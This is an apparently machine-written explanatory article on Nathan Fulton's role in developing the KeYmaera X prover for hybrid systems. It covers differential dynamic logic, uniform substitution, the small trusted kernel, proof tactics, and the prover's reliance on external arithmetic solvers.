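# Nathan Fulton and the KeYmaera X theorem prover for hybrid systems

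## Hybrid systems, their logic, and Fulton's part in the prover

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that people use to build mathematical proofs and that checks each step. It deals with hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps, such as the decisions of a control program, with continuous change, such as the motion of a car. André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the prover and first released it in 2015. Nathan Fulton, then one of Platzer's doctoral students, was among its core developers. In *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Platzer (2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the prover's applications.

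### Why software and motion belong in one proof

Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead. Its controller chooses once a second between accelerating at 2 m/s² and braking at 5 m/s². The car needs 10 metres to stop, so a program that compares the gap with the current braking distance will permit acceleration. A second later the car has covered 11 metres and is travelling at 12 m/s. It now needs 14.4 metres to stop, but the obstacle is 9 metres away.

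The program ran as written, and the equations of motion are the ordinary ones. The fault appears only when someone works out how a second of motion changes the situation in which the program made its choice. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer model such a car with a better rule. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical processes.) Their control software uses a condition that consists almost entirely of physics. The car may accelerate only if, after a full reaction time at top acceleration, the remaining gap would still exceed the braking distance from the new, higher speed.

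Their model also adds to the car's acceleration a disturbance that can take any value between two bounds. A road test samples one starting speed, one series of decisions and one pattern of disturbances. Speeds, positions and durations are real numbers, so the model has infinitely many runs and no test programme can cover them all. Testers can still estimate how often a failure occurs, but Fulton and Platzer think testing alone cannot establish even statistical safety for self-driving cars. A proof covers every run of the model, including the improbable ones. In their view, even a disturbance with a probability of 5% cannot safely be ignored, because it may well occur on a long enough drive.

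Testing has an advantage that no proof can match because it involves the actual car, while a proof about a hybrid system is about a mathematical model. Platzer illustrates this with a file that contains a verified model of a bouncing ball. Anyone can rename it as a car model and prove it again, but doing so won't make any car safer.

### Hybrid programs

The hybrid automaton is an established notation that describes a system as a diagram of operating modes, each with its own differential equations. In *KeYmaera X* (2015), the paper that introduced the prover, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues object that proofs about the components of an automaton do not combine into a proof about the whole. They instead use hybrid programs, Platzer's small programming language, whose statements include differential equations. A proof about a hybrid program can follow the program's structure piece by piece.

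In the following table, α and β stand for any hybrid programs, e for an arithmetic expression, and Q for a logical formula. The notation x' means the rate at which x changes.

| Statement | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | Assignment | x takes the value of e instantly |
| `x := *` | Arbitrary assignment | x takes some real value, no matter which |
| `?Q` | Test | If Q is true, the run continues with nothing changed; if Q is false, the run aborts and does not count |
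| `α ∪ β` | Choice | Either α or β runs |
| `α; β` | Sequence | α runs, then β |
| `α*` | Repetition | α runs any number of times in a row, possibly zero |
| `{x' = f(x) & Q}` | Differential equation with a domain | x changes continuously at the rate f(x) for any length of time, possibly zero, but only while Q stays true |

The language deliberately leaves open which side of a choice runs, how often a loop repeats and when a continuous motion stops, and it attaches no probabilities to any of them. Platzer gives two reasons for this. Designers do not know what the driver in front will do, so a model has to allow for all of it. They may also prefer to leave their own controller vague. A real car may decide when to speed up from the distance, the speed limit, the gear and the comfort of its passengers, but the model can just allow it to accelerate or brake. A proof about the vaguer model is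 easier to find, and it covers any controller whose behaviour stays within those options.

Where a designer wants a definite decision, tests supply it. Platzer's bouncing ball, with height x, velocity v and gravity g, looks like this:

`({x' = v, v' = −g & x ≥ 0}; (?x = 0; v := −c·v ∪ ?x ≠ 0))*`

The ball moves under gravity for some time, and the domain x ≥ 0 stops it from falling through the floor. The program then chooses between two branches. If the ball is on the ground, only the left branch passes its test, and the assignment reverses the velocity and scales it by a damping factor c between 0 and 1. If the ball is in the air, only the right branch passes, and nothing changes. Formally, the program may choose either branch, but exactly one can succeed in each state, so the choice works as an ordinary "if" statement.

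The formal meaning of a hybrid program is a relation between states, where a state assigns a real number to every variable. The relation contains the pair (ω, ν) if the program can start in state ω and finish in state ν. The relation for a choice is the union of its branches' relations, and the relation for a sequence is the composition of its parts' relations. The relation for a repetition contains every pair of states connected by a finite number of rounds, including zero rounds, which connect each state to itself. The relation for a differential equation contains (ω, ν) if a solution leads from ω to ν and stays within the domain throughout.

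### The box formula and the car

KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic (dL) to state and prove properties of hybrid programs. dL adds formulas about programs to the usual logic of real arithmetic, which includes operators such as "and", "not" and "for all". The most important of these formulas is the box formula [α]P, which means that the property P holds after every possible run of the program α. The companion formula ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run of α, which is useful for showing that a system can reach a goal. A typical safety claim has the form P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α.

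Logicians call a formula valid if it is true in every state, and a safety proof has to establish validity. For the bouncing ball, Platzer first tries the claim that a ball which starts at height H above the ground always stays between the ground and H. This formula is not valid because it makes no assumption about the initial velocity, and someone may have thrown the ball upwards. His corrected version adds that the ball starts at rest, that gravity is positive and that c equals 1. Users of the prover have to put such assumptions into the formula, where others can see and dispute them.

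The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of α. If α's tests always fail, it has no completed runs, so [α]P is true for any P. A modeller who writes too strict a test can therefore end up with a valid safety formula that doesn't describe a working machine.

Fulton and colleagues explain the logic with a car on a straight road, where p is its position, v its velocity and a its acceleration:

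`v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p' = v, v' = a})*] v ≥ 0`

The assumptions, to the left of the arrow, are that the car is not moving backwards at the start and that the constant A is positive. The program inside the box begins with the controller, which sets the acceleration either to A, to speed up, or to zero, to coast. The car's position then changes at the rate v and its velocity at the rate a. This motion can last any length of time because the differential equation has no domain constraint. The star means that the control decision and the motion repeat any number of times. The property to prove, v ≥ 0, comes after the box. The formula means that a car that starts at rest or moving forwards, and only accelerates or coasts, never rolls backwards.

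The formula describes the velocity at the end of a run, but it also covers the velocity during the drive. A motion may stop at any moment and the loop may end there, so each instant of a long drive is also the last instant of some shorter run. A and the initial v are symbols, so a single proof covers all their permitted values. Both assumptions are needed: a car that starts at −1 m/s and coasts keeps rolling backwards, and with a negative A the controller could "accelerate" the car into reverse.

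This is a modest safety property, since the model has no obstacle and no brakes. Adding brakes alone would make the formula false, because constant deceleration, continued for long enough, pushes the velocity below zero. In their slides for the conference talk, Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues (2015) use a variant in which the controller can brake, and they restrict the differential equation to the domain v ≥ 0. The restriction is physically reasonable, since brakes stop a car and do not drive it backwards. But it also makes much of the formula's conclusion an assumption of the model, so a reader of a verified model should check its domains as closely as its conclusion.

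### Who did what

Differential dynamic logic is older than the prover. Platzer published it as sole author in 2007 and 2008, according to the KeYmaera X project's own list, *Publications*. He received his doctorate from the University of Oldenburg in 2008. He is also the sole author of the papers on the uniform substitution calculus, the form of the logic that KeYmaera X implements. Fulton joined him as a doctoral student in autumn 2013, according to Platzer's curriculum vitae (2022).

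According to the KeYmaera X website, the prover was first released to the public on 18 April 2015. Its developers presented a paper on it that August in Berlin at CADE, the Conference on Automated Deduction, and described it as a fresh start to replace an earlier prover, KeYmaera. Fulton finished his doctorate in November 2018 with the thesis "Verifiably Safe Autonomy for Cyber-Physical Systems". The prover is open source, and its developers have released new versions since he left.

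| Contribution | Authors, in the order of the paper | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Differential dynamic logic | Platzer | 2007–08 |
| Runtime monitors (ModelPlex) | Mitsch, Platzer | 2014, 2016 |
| Uniform substitution calculus | Platzer | 2015, 2017 |
| The prover KeYmaera X | Fulton, Mitsch, Quesel, Völp, Platzer | 2015 |
| Machine-checked soundness of the logic | Bohrer, Rahli, Vukotic, Völp, Platzer | 2017 |
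| The tactic language Bellerophon | Fulton, Mitsch, Bohrer, Platzer | 2017 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Fulton, Platzer | 2018 |

Fulton is listed first on the 2015 paper, but the names are in alphabetical order except for Platzer, the head of the group, who is last, so the order does not show who contributed most. Mitsch, Quesel and Völp were postdoctoral researchers in the group at the time. The paper on Bellerophon, the language in which users and developers of KeYmaera X program their proofs, is better evidence of Fulton's contribution. He is listed before Mitsch and Bohrer, which is not alphabetical order, and in computer science the first author is usually the main contributor.

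There is less public evidence of Fulton's part in writing the code itself. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Nathan Fulton* page calls him "a core developer", which fits the evidence and allows for other core developers. *KeYmaera X Theorem Prover for Hybrid Systems*, the project page at KIT, Platzer's present university in Karlsruhe, credits ten developers and lists Fulton third, after Platzer and Mitsch. Neither page specifies who wrote which parts of the program.

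Some of the money came from the Future of Life Institute, which seldom funds theorem provers. The institute was founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, and it supported Platzer through its AI safety programme. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, gives the recommended amount as $200,000 and the project's title as "Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems". Platzer used ACAS X to argue for the project. His earlier prover had coped with that system, but only with considerable labour. He proposed to reduce this labour because, although it was justified for equipment used worldwide, it would deter most other developers.

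By the autumn of 2016 the grant had paid for major contributions to KeYmaera X. Kumar lists an initial public release of the source code under a free licence, with an improved framework for programming proofs, and several later releases with changes that the group made after watching students use the prover. The framework included tactics for replacing one part of a large formula with an equivalent part without taking the rest of the formula apart. The grant also supported tutorials and talks that Fulton gave or shared in, and a paper by Fulton and Platzer on proof certificates, which are records of a proof that others can check independently.

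Nearly all of this improved the prover in general. The group left models of AI-based controllers for the second year. As far as the papers show, KeYmaera X began without the grant. The 2015 paper acknowledges the US National Science Foundation and a European grant. The Institute first appears, alongside other funders, in *Bellerophon*, a 2017 paper by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues.

After his doctorate, Fulton worked as a research scientist at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and as a senior applied scientist at Amazon Web Services. He is now a senior research scientist and manager at IBM Research, where he is responsible for AI models for code and structured data, according to IBM Research's *Nathan Fulton* page.

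## One rule in three provers: uniform substitution and the small kernel

The car in the example above either accelerates or coasts, so a proof that it never rolls backwards has to cover both. The rule for such a choice is that P holds after every run of α ∪ β exactly when it holds after every run of α and after every run of β. Platzer's group has implemented this rule in three theorem provers, KeYmaera (2007), KeYmaeraD (2011) and KeYmaera X (2015). *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) compares them. The three provers implement nearly the same logic but share no code, so most of their differences come from how their developers built them. Mitsch and Platzer both work on KeYmaera X and prefer its design, but they include enough of the code for readers to judge for themselves.

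### The rule for choice, three times

KeYmaera 3, a later version of the 2007 prover, extends KeY, a prover for Java programs. Its rules are "taclets", short text patterns that specify what to find and what to replace it with. The taclet for choice finds a goal of the form [α ∪ β]P and replaces it with two goals, [α]P and [β]P. It is seven lines long, but its placeholders have no meaning of their own, so each time the prover uses it, Java code has to check that α stands for a hybrid program and that the brackets around it are a box. A second taclet handles choices among the assumptions, and two more handle ⟨α ∪ β⟩P.

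Logicians call such a pattern an axiom schema because it stands for infinitely many axioms. A schema looks like a formula on paper, but Platzer (2016) points out in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* that in a prover it is an algorithm that accepts infinitely many formulas under certain side conditions. One of his examples replaces a differential equation with its solution. The code must check that the supposed solution solves the equation and starts from the right value, and that the time variable is not already in use. If the code omits any of these checks, the prover can accept false statements.

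KeYmaeraD has no pattern language. Its choice rule is a Scala function of about a dozen lines that looks up a formula, tests whether it is a box around a choice, builds the two smaller box formulas and joins them with "and". Anyone who reads Scala can see what the function does, but users can write new rules like it anywhere in the program, and nothing stops them from writing a false one.

KeYmaera X stores the rule as a single formula:

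`[a ∪ b]P ↔ [a]P ∧ [b]P`

Here a, b and P are symbols of the logic itself, so no code has to interpret them as placeholders. The symbols a and b stand for programs with unspecified behaviour, and P for an unspecified property. The line is therefore an ordinary dL formula, and it is valid whatever the three symbols mean.

### Deriving an instance

A proof about a particular system needs an instance of the axiom for that system, and KeYmaera X gets it by uniform substitution. This rule replaces the symbols in a proved formula everywhere at once. The logician Alonzo Church used it for first-order logic, and Platzer adapted it to hybrid programs.

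Suppose the goal is to show that x ≥ 0 holds after a program that either adds 1 to x or lets x grow at the rate x. Mitsch and Platzer use these replacements:

| Symbol | Replacement |
|---|---|
| a | `x := x + 1` |
| b | `{x' = x}` |
| P | `x ≥ 0` |

The kernel applies all three to the stored axiom and obtains an equivalence whose left side is the goal, `[x := x + 1 ∪ {x' = x}] x ≥ 0`. The right side joins two smaller claims with "and": `[x := x + 1] x ≥ 0`, about only the assignment, and `[{x' = x}] x ≥ 0`, about only the differential equation. The prover can therefore replace the goal with these two claims and prove each separately.

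KeYmaera X finds the right replacements by comparing the goal with the left side of the axiom, in code outside the kernel. If that code makes a mistake, the kernel either rejects the substitution or derives a true formula that doesn't help prove the goal. The proof gets stuck, but the prover does not accept anything false.

### Why the kernel checks the variables

Blind replacement would be unsound. Another axiom of KeYmaera X is p → [a]p. The small p stands for a statement that does not depend on any variable, so no program can change whether it is true, and the axiom is valid. Now put x ≥ 0 for p and x := x − 1 for a:

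`x ≥ 0 → [x := x − 1] x ≥ 0`

The assumption is true at x = 0, but the program then sets x to −1, which makes the conclusion false. Platzer (2018) gives this example in *A Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic* to show why the kernel has to reject some substitutions.

To decide which ones, the kernel computes two sets of variables from the text of the formulas and programs. The bound variables of a program are those it may write to. The free variables of a formula are, roughly, those whose initial values can affect whether it is true. When a substitution changes the formula behind a box, it must not introduce a free variable that the program in the box binds. In the example, the program binds x and the formula x ≥ 0 introduces x, so the substitution has no result. Using y ≥ 0 instead is allowed, and the kernel derives that subtracting 1 from x does not make y negative.

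In the choice axiom example, P became x ≥ 0 even though the program x := x + 1 writes to x. The kernel accepted the substitution because the capital P stands for a statement that may depend on every variable. The choice axiom is valid even for such statements, so x ≥ 0 introduces no dependence that the axiom did not already allow. The source code writes `p(||)` for the capital P and `p()` for the small p. An axiom's formula therefore shows what its symbols may depend on, whereas part of that information for a taclet is in Java code.

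Platzer proved that uniform substitution with this check is sound, which means that it derives only valid formulas from valid formulas. He shows that replacing p with x ≥ 0 in a formula gives the same truth value as keeping the formula and changing the meaning of p, so that p is true exactly if x ≥ 0 is true in the starting state. The original formula is valid, so it is true under every meaning of p, including this one, and the rewritten formula must therefore be true as well. The variable check is necessary because the new meaning of p is fixed in the starting state. If a program inside a box changed x, that meaning would be out of date by the time the formula after the box used it.

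The check is conservative and rejects some substitutions that would be sound, so the user has to find another way to do the proof. In the program `(?false; x := 42) ∪ z := x + 1`, for example, the test always fails, so the assignment to x never takes effect. The kernel still counts x as bound because it determines bound variables from the program's syntax alone.

KeYmaera X uses these refusals when it handles assignments such as x := 2. The simplest method is to replace x with 2 in whatever follows, but this fails if a differential equation then changes x. Early versions of the prover tried to predict from the formula whether the replacement was safe. Mitsch and Platzer found this too error-prone because the prediction had to reproduce the kernel's own check exactly. The current version tries the replacement and, if the kernel rejects it, renames the old x and adds x = 2 as an assumption.

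### How a rule pattern can go wrong

The older designs work well for choice. KeYmaera 3 even applies its taclet more generally than the text specifies. If a goal has assumptions, both new goals inherit them, which is correct because both branches start in the state that the assumptions describe.

Loops are different. To prove that P holds after any number of runs of α, one picks a loop invariant J and proves three things:

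- J is true at the start.
- If J is true, it is still true after one more run of α.
- If J is true, so is P.

An assumption about the starting state can help prove that J is true at the start, but the other two proofs must not use it, because the loop may have changed the variables by then. Mitsch and Platzer warn that a carelessly written loop taclet would carry the assumptions into all three proofs.

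A hypothetical example shows how this error could let the prover accept a false claim. Let x start at 0, let the loop repeat x := x + 1, and take x ≤ 1 as both the invariant and the property to prove. The invariant holds at the start, since 0 ≤ 1, and it trivially implies the property because the two are the same. If the rule wrongly keeps the assumption x = 0, the induction step requires only that x ≤ 1 still holds after adding 1 to 0, and it does. The prover would then accept that x never exceeds 1, although x is 2 after two iterations. Without the assumption x = 0, the induction step has to work for every x ≤ 1, and it fails at x = 1.

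KeYmaera 3 avoids the mistake by putting "for all values of x" in front of the induction step, and doing the same for every other variable the loop may change. Assumptions about the old x then don't apply to the new one. The code that adds these quantifiers is 788 lines of Java, which Mitsch and Platzer call complex, and the soundness of the loop rule depends on it. KeYmaeraD instead discards all the assumptions. This is sound and takes 61 lines, but users have to copy every fact they still need into the invariant, even facts about constants.

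In KeYmaera X the principle is again a formula:

`P ∧ [a*](P → [a]P) → [a*]P`

The condition that one more round preserves P is inside the scope of the box [a*], so it must hold in every state the loop can reach. In the example, it fails after one round, when x is 1. The axiom needs no side condition about assumptions because the box already requires the condition to hold in all those states.

KeYmaera X still carries some assumptions along for the user's convenience, and its developers have made mistakes in choosing them. An early version of the code for loops lost the fact b > 0 when it appeared in a combined assumption such as x = 1 ∧ b > 0, so some provable statements could not be proved. The main practical argument for the design is that developers soon notice when a proof stops working, but hardly anyone notices when a prover becomes able to prove something false.

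### Only the kernel can create a proof

Uniform substitution would offer little protection if other parts of the program could declare a formula proved without using it. KeYmaera X prevents this with a design named after LCF, a prover that Robin Milner described in 1972. Isabelle, a widely used general-purpose prover, has the same design.

In an LCF-style prover, a proof is a data object that only the kernel can create. In KeYmaera X, each object contains a conclusion and a list of subgoals, and it certifies that the conclusion follows from them. A proof starts with a trivially correct object, whose conclusion and only subgoal are both the conjecture. Each kernel operation replaces a subgoal with others that imply it, or removes a subgoal that is already established. When the list is empty, the conjecture is proved. The rest of the program, including the user interface and the tactics that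 search for proofs, can read these objects and request operations on them but cannot alter them.

Mitsch and Platzer classify only KeYmaera X, of the three provers, as LCF-style. In KeYmaeraD, for example, the code that runs proof scripts must also combine the steps correctly, so an error there could produce a false theorem.

In 2015 the KeYmaera X kernel contained the data types for formulas and proofs, the axioms, the rules for substitution and renaming, and a set of rules for connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". The logic doesn't need the last group, but Fulton and colleagues included it because it makes proof search much faster and is easy to check. They reported that the kernel had about 1,700 lines of Scala and 49 axioms, from which another 17 were derived. They did not count a further 1,700 lines for parsing and printing as part of the kernel. To justify this, they had the prover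 print each formula, read it back in and compare the two. The official statement of what has been proved is the printed formula, not the text in the user's file.

Mitsch and Platzer's figures for 2020 allow a comparison of the three provers, in rounded lines of code:

| Prover | Core: data structures, rules and reasoning | Core plus parsing, printing and solver interfaces | Whole program |
|---|---|---|---|
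| KeYmaera 3 | 105,000 | 136,000 | 182,000 |
| KeYmaeraD | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| KeYmaera X | 2,000 | 7,000 | 64,000 |

By then KeYmaera X had 54 axioms, five further rules stated as formulas, and about 400 tactics outside the kernel.

A smaller kernel is easier to inspect, but line counts are imperfect evidence that a prover deserves trust. The comparison depends on which lines are counted. KeYmaera 3 is about fifty times as large as KeYmaera X by the narrow count and about twenty times by the wide one. KeYmaeraD is the smallest by the wide count, yet it offers the least protection against false rules. Even a short kernel can contain a false axiom. The axioms cannot be proved within the system, so one wrong line among them could undermine every proof that uses it.

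The counts also leave out software that the kernel relies on. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that the prover depends on Scala handling pattern matching correctly. It also accepts answers about real arithmetic from external programs such as Mathematica, and the table counts only the code that communicates with them. The share of the code that cannot make the prover unsound may be a more useful number. In KeYmaera X, nearly nine-tenths of the code lies outside even the wide count, so developers can experiment with it freely.

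The small kernel makes proofs slower. KeYmaera X may need a series of axioms and substitutions to do what KeYmaera 3 does in one built-in step, and Mitsch and Platzer concede that its tactics are still less efficient than the older prover's search.

### Who checks the kernel?

A kernel can fail because the theory behind it is wrong or because the code does not follow the theory. Researchers have tackled the first problem directly, but for the second they have mostly looked for ways to recheck individual proofs without relying on the Scala code.

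For speed, KeYmaera X does not store the steps of a proof, so a finished proof object certifies a result without showing how the prover reached it. A user who doubts the kernel can only examine the kernel itself. Fulton and Platzer's 2016 paper on proof certificates addresses this problem for individual proofs. It extends dL to a "logic of proofs" by adding proof terms, which are expressions that record a deduction, and formulas stating that a given term proves a given claim. A separate and much simpler program could then check the term without repeating the search. The paper supplies the format for these proofs and the theory behind it but does not verify the Scala code. However, a user who has an independently checked term no longer needs to trust that code for that proof.

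The soundness of the theory originally rested on Platzer's proofs on paper. In 2017 Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked it by computer, once in Isabelle and once in Coq, two provers with different logical foundations. They also covered features that users need in practice, such as systems of differential equations. Their result makes it very unlikely that the calculus, at least in the form they formalised, contains a false axiom or an unsound substitution rule. It does not rule out mistakes in the Scala code that implements the theory.

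Bohrer and colleagues also built proof checkers inside the two formalisations, which showed that a verified kernel was feasible. According to Bohrer's *KeYmaera X Verification*, an extension of this work, published in 2018, exported proof terms for actual safety proofs from KeYmaera X and checked them with a verified checker. This covered only those individual proofs, and the Scala kernel remained in everyday use. In 2020 Mitsch and Platzer wrote that verification had not yet produced a kernel fast enough to replace it.

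The newest formalisation is dLean (2026), in which Enes and Prebet represent dL and uniform substitution in the Lean 4 prover. Like the Isabelle and Coq versions, it formalises the theory of dL. Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, used it to build a checker for individual results about differential equations. Engineers often rely on programs that calculate a region guaranteed to contain every solution for a limited time. These programs are fast, complicated and mostly unverified. Qian and Platzer's checker takes such a program's output and some intermediate data, and tests whether they justify a given safety claim. They proved in Lean that any claim the checker accepts is valid in dL.

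Qian and Platzer tried the checker on 17 results from three established tools. It accepted all eight results from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejected region may still be correct for reasons the checker does not consider, but Qian and Platzer went on to find simple cases in which both Flow* and JuliaReach were wrong. For the equation x' = x², Flow* calculated an upper limit that the true solution exceeds by about 0.00000013, and it certified a safety condition that the solution violates. Even an error this small matters because these tools are meant to give limits that the solution cannot cross.

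Qian and Platzer also wrote a version of the checker for KeYmaera X, as a tactic that leaves the kernel unchanged. It is far slower than the Lean checker. On one problem it took 459 seconds for the first 10 of 10,001 steps, while the Lean checker finished all of them in 103 seconds. They attribute the gap mainly to arithmetic, which KeYmaera X hands to general-purpose solvers. The Lean checker gains some of its speed by running as compiled code, so its users have to trust Lean's compiler as well as Lean's kernel. OpenAI's GPT Astra helped to write both checkers. This matters less for soundness because Lean has checked the proof that its version accepts only valid claims, and the KeYmaera X version can do only what the KeYmaera X kernel allows.

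## Proving that a car never rolls backwards: tactics and automation

The kernel performs only small steps, so a proof about even a simple car would be tedious to build by hand. Users of KeYmaera X rely on tactics, programs that search for a proof or assemble one and ask the kernel to perform each step. In their 2015 paper, Fulton and colleagues give a complete tactic for the car that either accelerates at the rate A or coasts:

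`v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 → [((a := A ∪ a := 0); {p' = v, v' = a})*] v ≥ 0`

Their general-purpose tactic, Master, proves this formula by itself once it has the loop invariant. They write out the longer version because it shows the structure of the proof.

### From the loop to arithmetic

The tactic begins with the outermost operator, the arrow, and works inwards. It turns v ≥ 0 and A > 0 into assumptions, which leaves the box formula to prove. The program in the box is a loop, so the tactic needs a loop invariant. Here the property itself, v ≥ 0, will do. The goal then splits into the usual three:

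- **Base case:** v ≥ 0 is true at the start. This is one of the assumptions.
- **Induction step:** if v ≥ 0 is true, it is still true after one more pass.
- **Use case:** the invariant implies the property. The two are the same formula.

Only the induction step involves the car's behaviour:

`v ≥ 0 → [(a := A ∪ a := 0); {p' = v, v' = a}] v ≥ 0`

The assumption A > 0 is still available because nothing in the program changes A. The tactic separates the control decision from the motion that follows it, and then uses the choice axiom to get one goal for each decision. If the car accelerates, a equals A, and the goal is `[{p' = v, v' = A}] v ≥ 0`. Under constant acceleration the velocity after t seconds is v + A·t, so the tactic can replace the differential equation with its solution:

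`∀t (t ≥ 0 → v + A·t ≥ 0)`

The position has dropped out because the property does not mention it. This leaves a statement of real arithmetic, which is true because v, A and t are all at least zero. The coasting branch ends with v + 0·t ≥ 0, which is even easier. Quantifier elimination, a procedure that decides statements of real arithmetic by removing "for all" and "there exists", proves both.

In the slides for a 2017 talk, Fulton and colleagues describe how untrusted code proposes a solution to a differential equation and a tactic then proves it correct. The two older provers did not require this proof. According to Mitsch and Platzer, KeYmaera 3 used solutions from Mathematica or a Java library without proving them correct, and KeYmaeraD even accepted solutions typed in by the user.

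### What changes when the car can brake

In the braking variant from the 2015 slides by Fulton and colleagues, the controller chooses between a := A and a := −B. Without the domain v ≥ 0, the proof runs as before until the braking branch reaches its arithmetic:

`∀t (t ≥ 0 → v − B·t ≥ 0)`

The claim that the car never rolls backwards is false in this model, so no tactic can prove it. A car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² has a velocity of 10 − 15 = −5 m/s after 3 seconds, which means it is rolling backwards.

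With the domain in place, the arithmetic gains an assumption about every moment s up to t:

`∀t (t ≥ 0 → (∀s (0 ≤ s ≤ t → v − B·s ≥ 0) → v − B·t ≥ 0))`

For s = t, the assumption is the same as the conclusion, so the formula is true whatever B is. The proof is now easy because a motion that makes the velocity negative no longer counts as a run. The safety formula would still be valid if the controller could choose any acceleration, however negative, so the theorem provides no evidence that the brakes or the controller are any good.

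The domain also has the side effect of ruling out any run in which the car stands still for even one second, although real cars often wait with the brakes on. If the controller brakes when the car is already stopped, any further deceleration would make the velocity negative at once, so the motion can only last zero seconds. The controller's only other option is to accelerate. Adding a := 0 as a third option would fix this.

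This does not make the domain a mistake. Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *KeYmaera X Tutorial*, add the same bound to their car model, then put a condition on acceleration because it is not always safe. A property about an obstacle does not follow from v ≥ 0, so its proof has to use the controller's condition.

### How tactics fit together

Users build larger tactics from smaller ones with a few operators, called combinators. In the notation of 2017, where e and f stand for any tactics, the main ones are:

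- **Sequence,** `e ; f`, runs e and then runs f on the result.
- **Alternative,** `e | f`, runs e and, if e fails, runs f.
- **Repetition,** `e*`, runs e for as long as it applies, which may be forever.
- **Branching,** `<(e, f)`, runs e on the first of two goals and f on the second.

In 2015, the prover handled an alternative between tactics by running the first one if it was applicable to the goal, and if that tactic then failed, the whole alternative failed. Under the later rule, the prover tries the next option after a failure, so a list of alternatives can serve as a search. The general-purpose tactic, by then written `master`, is essentially such a list inside a repetition. In its simplified published form, it goes through every open goal and tries logical simplification, the standard axiom for the next program statement, quantifier elimination, and then the methods for loops and differential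 equations.

A mistake in a tactic cannot produce a proof of a false statement, since only the kernel can create proof objects. If someone gives the car tactic the invariant v ≥ 1, the base case fails because the car may start at rest. With v ≥ −1, the base case and the induction step can be proved, but the use case fails because a velocity of −1 satisfies the invariant and violates the property. In both cases, the user is left with an unprovable goal.

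Mitsch and Platzer point out that a tactic may waste effort by looping several times before it completes a correct proof. Developers can easily overlook this because KeYmaera X does not keep a record of its steps.

The developers first hoped to gain speed by running tactics in parallel. Fulton and colleagues described a scheduler with one worker thread for each processor core. It could work on several goals at once, or try several tactics on the same goal, for example with different invariants, needing only one to succeed. Five years later, Mitsch and Platzer called the reliance on aggressive concurrency during development "a misguided idea". When a tactic failed, developers could not reliably reproduce the failure in the same order, which made the cause almost impossible to find. The replacement framework runs tactics one after another unless their author explicitly requests parallel execution,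 and they report that it works much better in practice.

### What Bellerophon added

The 2015 prover already had combinators. In 2017, Fulton and colleagues developed them into Bellerophon, a programming language that people can use on its own or inside Scala, and gave it a large library of tactics for hybrid systems. Much of the library deals with differential equations that have no convenient solution, where the method used for the car would fail.

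Their main example is a skydiver who must land at a safe speed. Air resistance grows with the square of the velocity and changes abruptly when the parachute opens. The skydiver may keep the parachute closed only if their speed would still be below a limit after falling for a full reaction time T without air resistance. This limit is the speed at which the drag of an open parachute balances gravity.

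The proof for the closed parachute compares rates of change. Drag can only slow the fall, so the downward speed grows no faster than it would under gravity alone. Bellerophon's tactic `dI` proves such facts from the differential equation without solving it, and `dC` then adds each proved fact to the equation's domain so that later steps can use it.

For the open parachute, this comparison is not enough. The skydiver's speed approaches the limit without reaching it, so the safety margin keeps shrinking. The slides explain the remedy with a simpler equation, x' = −x, which makes x shrink towards zero. To prove that x stays positive, the tactic `dG` adds an imaginary variable y that grows at the rate y' = y/2, with a starting value that makes x·y² equal to 1. The rate of change of x·y² is

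`x'·y² + 2·x·y·y' = −x·y² + x·y² = 0`

The product therefore stays at 1, which would be impossible if x were zero or negative. Logicians call y a differential ghost because it has no counterpart in the physical system. Bellerophon can often find suitable ghosts automatically.

The talk slides also give figures for four larger theorems. The first three concern safety, and the last is a liveness theorem, about reaching a goal:

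| Theorem | Axiom applications | Conceptual steps | Lines of Bellerophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 30,355 | 71 | 12 |
| Passive-friendly safety | 68,620 | 140 | 45 |
| Orientation safety | 173,989 | 108 | 15 |
| Pass-intersection liveness | 61,878 | 440 | 234 |

In the proof of orientation safety, each line of Bellerophon accounts for about 11,600 axiom applications on average. For the liveness theorem the average is only about 260, so people had to supply far more of that proof themselves. Line counts don't include the time spent finding the right lines, which is usually most of the work.

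### Arithmetic comes from outside

KeYmaera X leaves real arithmetic to external solvers, so its kernel does not check the last step of the car proof. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists Z3, Mathematica and Wolfram Engine as the trusted solvers. If one of them wrongly confirmed that v − B·t is never negative, the prover would accept that the car with unrestricted braking never rolls backwards.

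Fulton and colleagues limited this risk in several ways. The prover uses arithmetic only at the ends of branches, after the kernel has dealt with the programs. It stores each arithmetic fact as a lemma with the finished proof, so a sceptic can check the same facts with a different solver. A user can also leave the arithmetic statements as explicit assumptions, and the theorem then means that the system is safe if they are true.

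A second solver cannot always confirm a result. HHLPy, another prover in the 2026 competition, can use Z3 or Wolfram Engine, and its developers found that either could prove most of their arithmetic conditions, but that some could be proved by only one of them. Z3 was better at handling complicated logical structure, and Wolfram Engine at handling decimals and quantifiers.

Solvers can also be very slow. In the skydiver proof, the last step for the closed parachute amounts to showing that if a ≥ b ≥ c > d, then a > d. Quantifier elimination took at least 15 minutes on a 32-core machine when the full physical expressions stood in place of the letters. Fulton and colleagues avoided this by proving the abstract form first and then substituting the expressions.

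Speed is also why the prover still depends on outside software. The 2017 paper mentions a safer method, in which a solver supplies a witness that the prover can check for itself, but the developers preferred ordinary solvers because they were faster. Mitsch, Platzer and two colleagues published a verified procedure for quadratic arithmetic in 2021. A verified solver for KeYmaera X based on that work was still under development in 2026.

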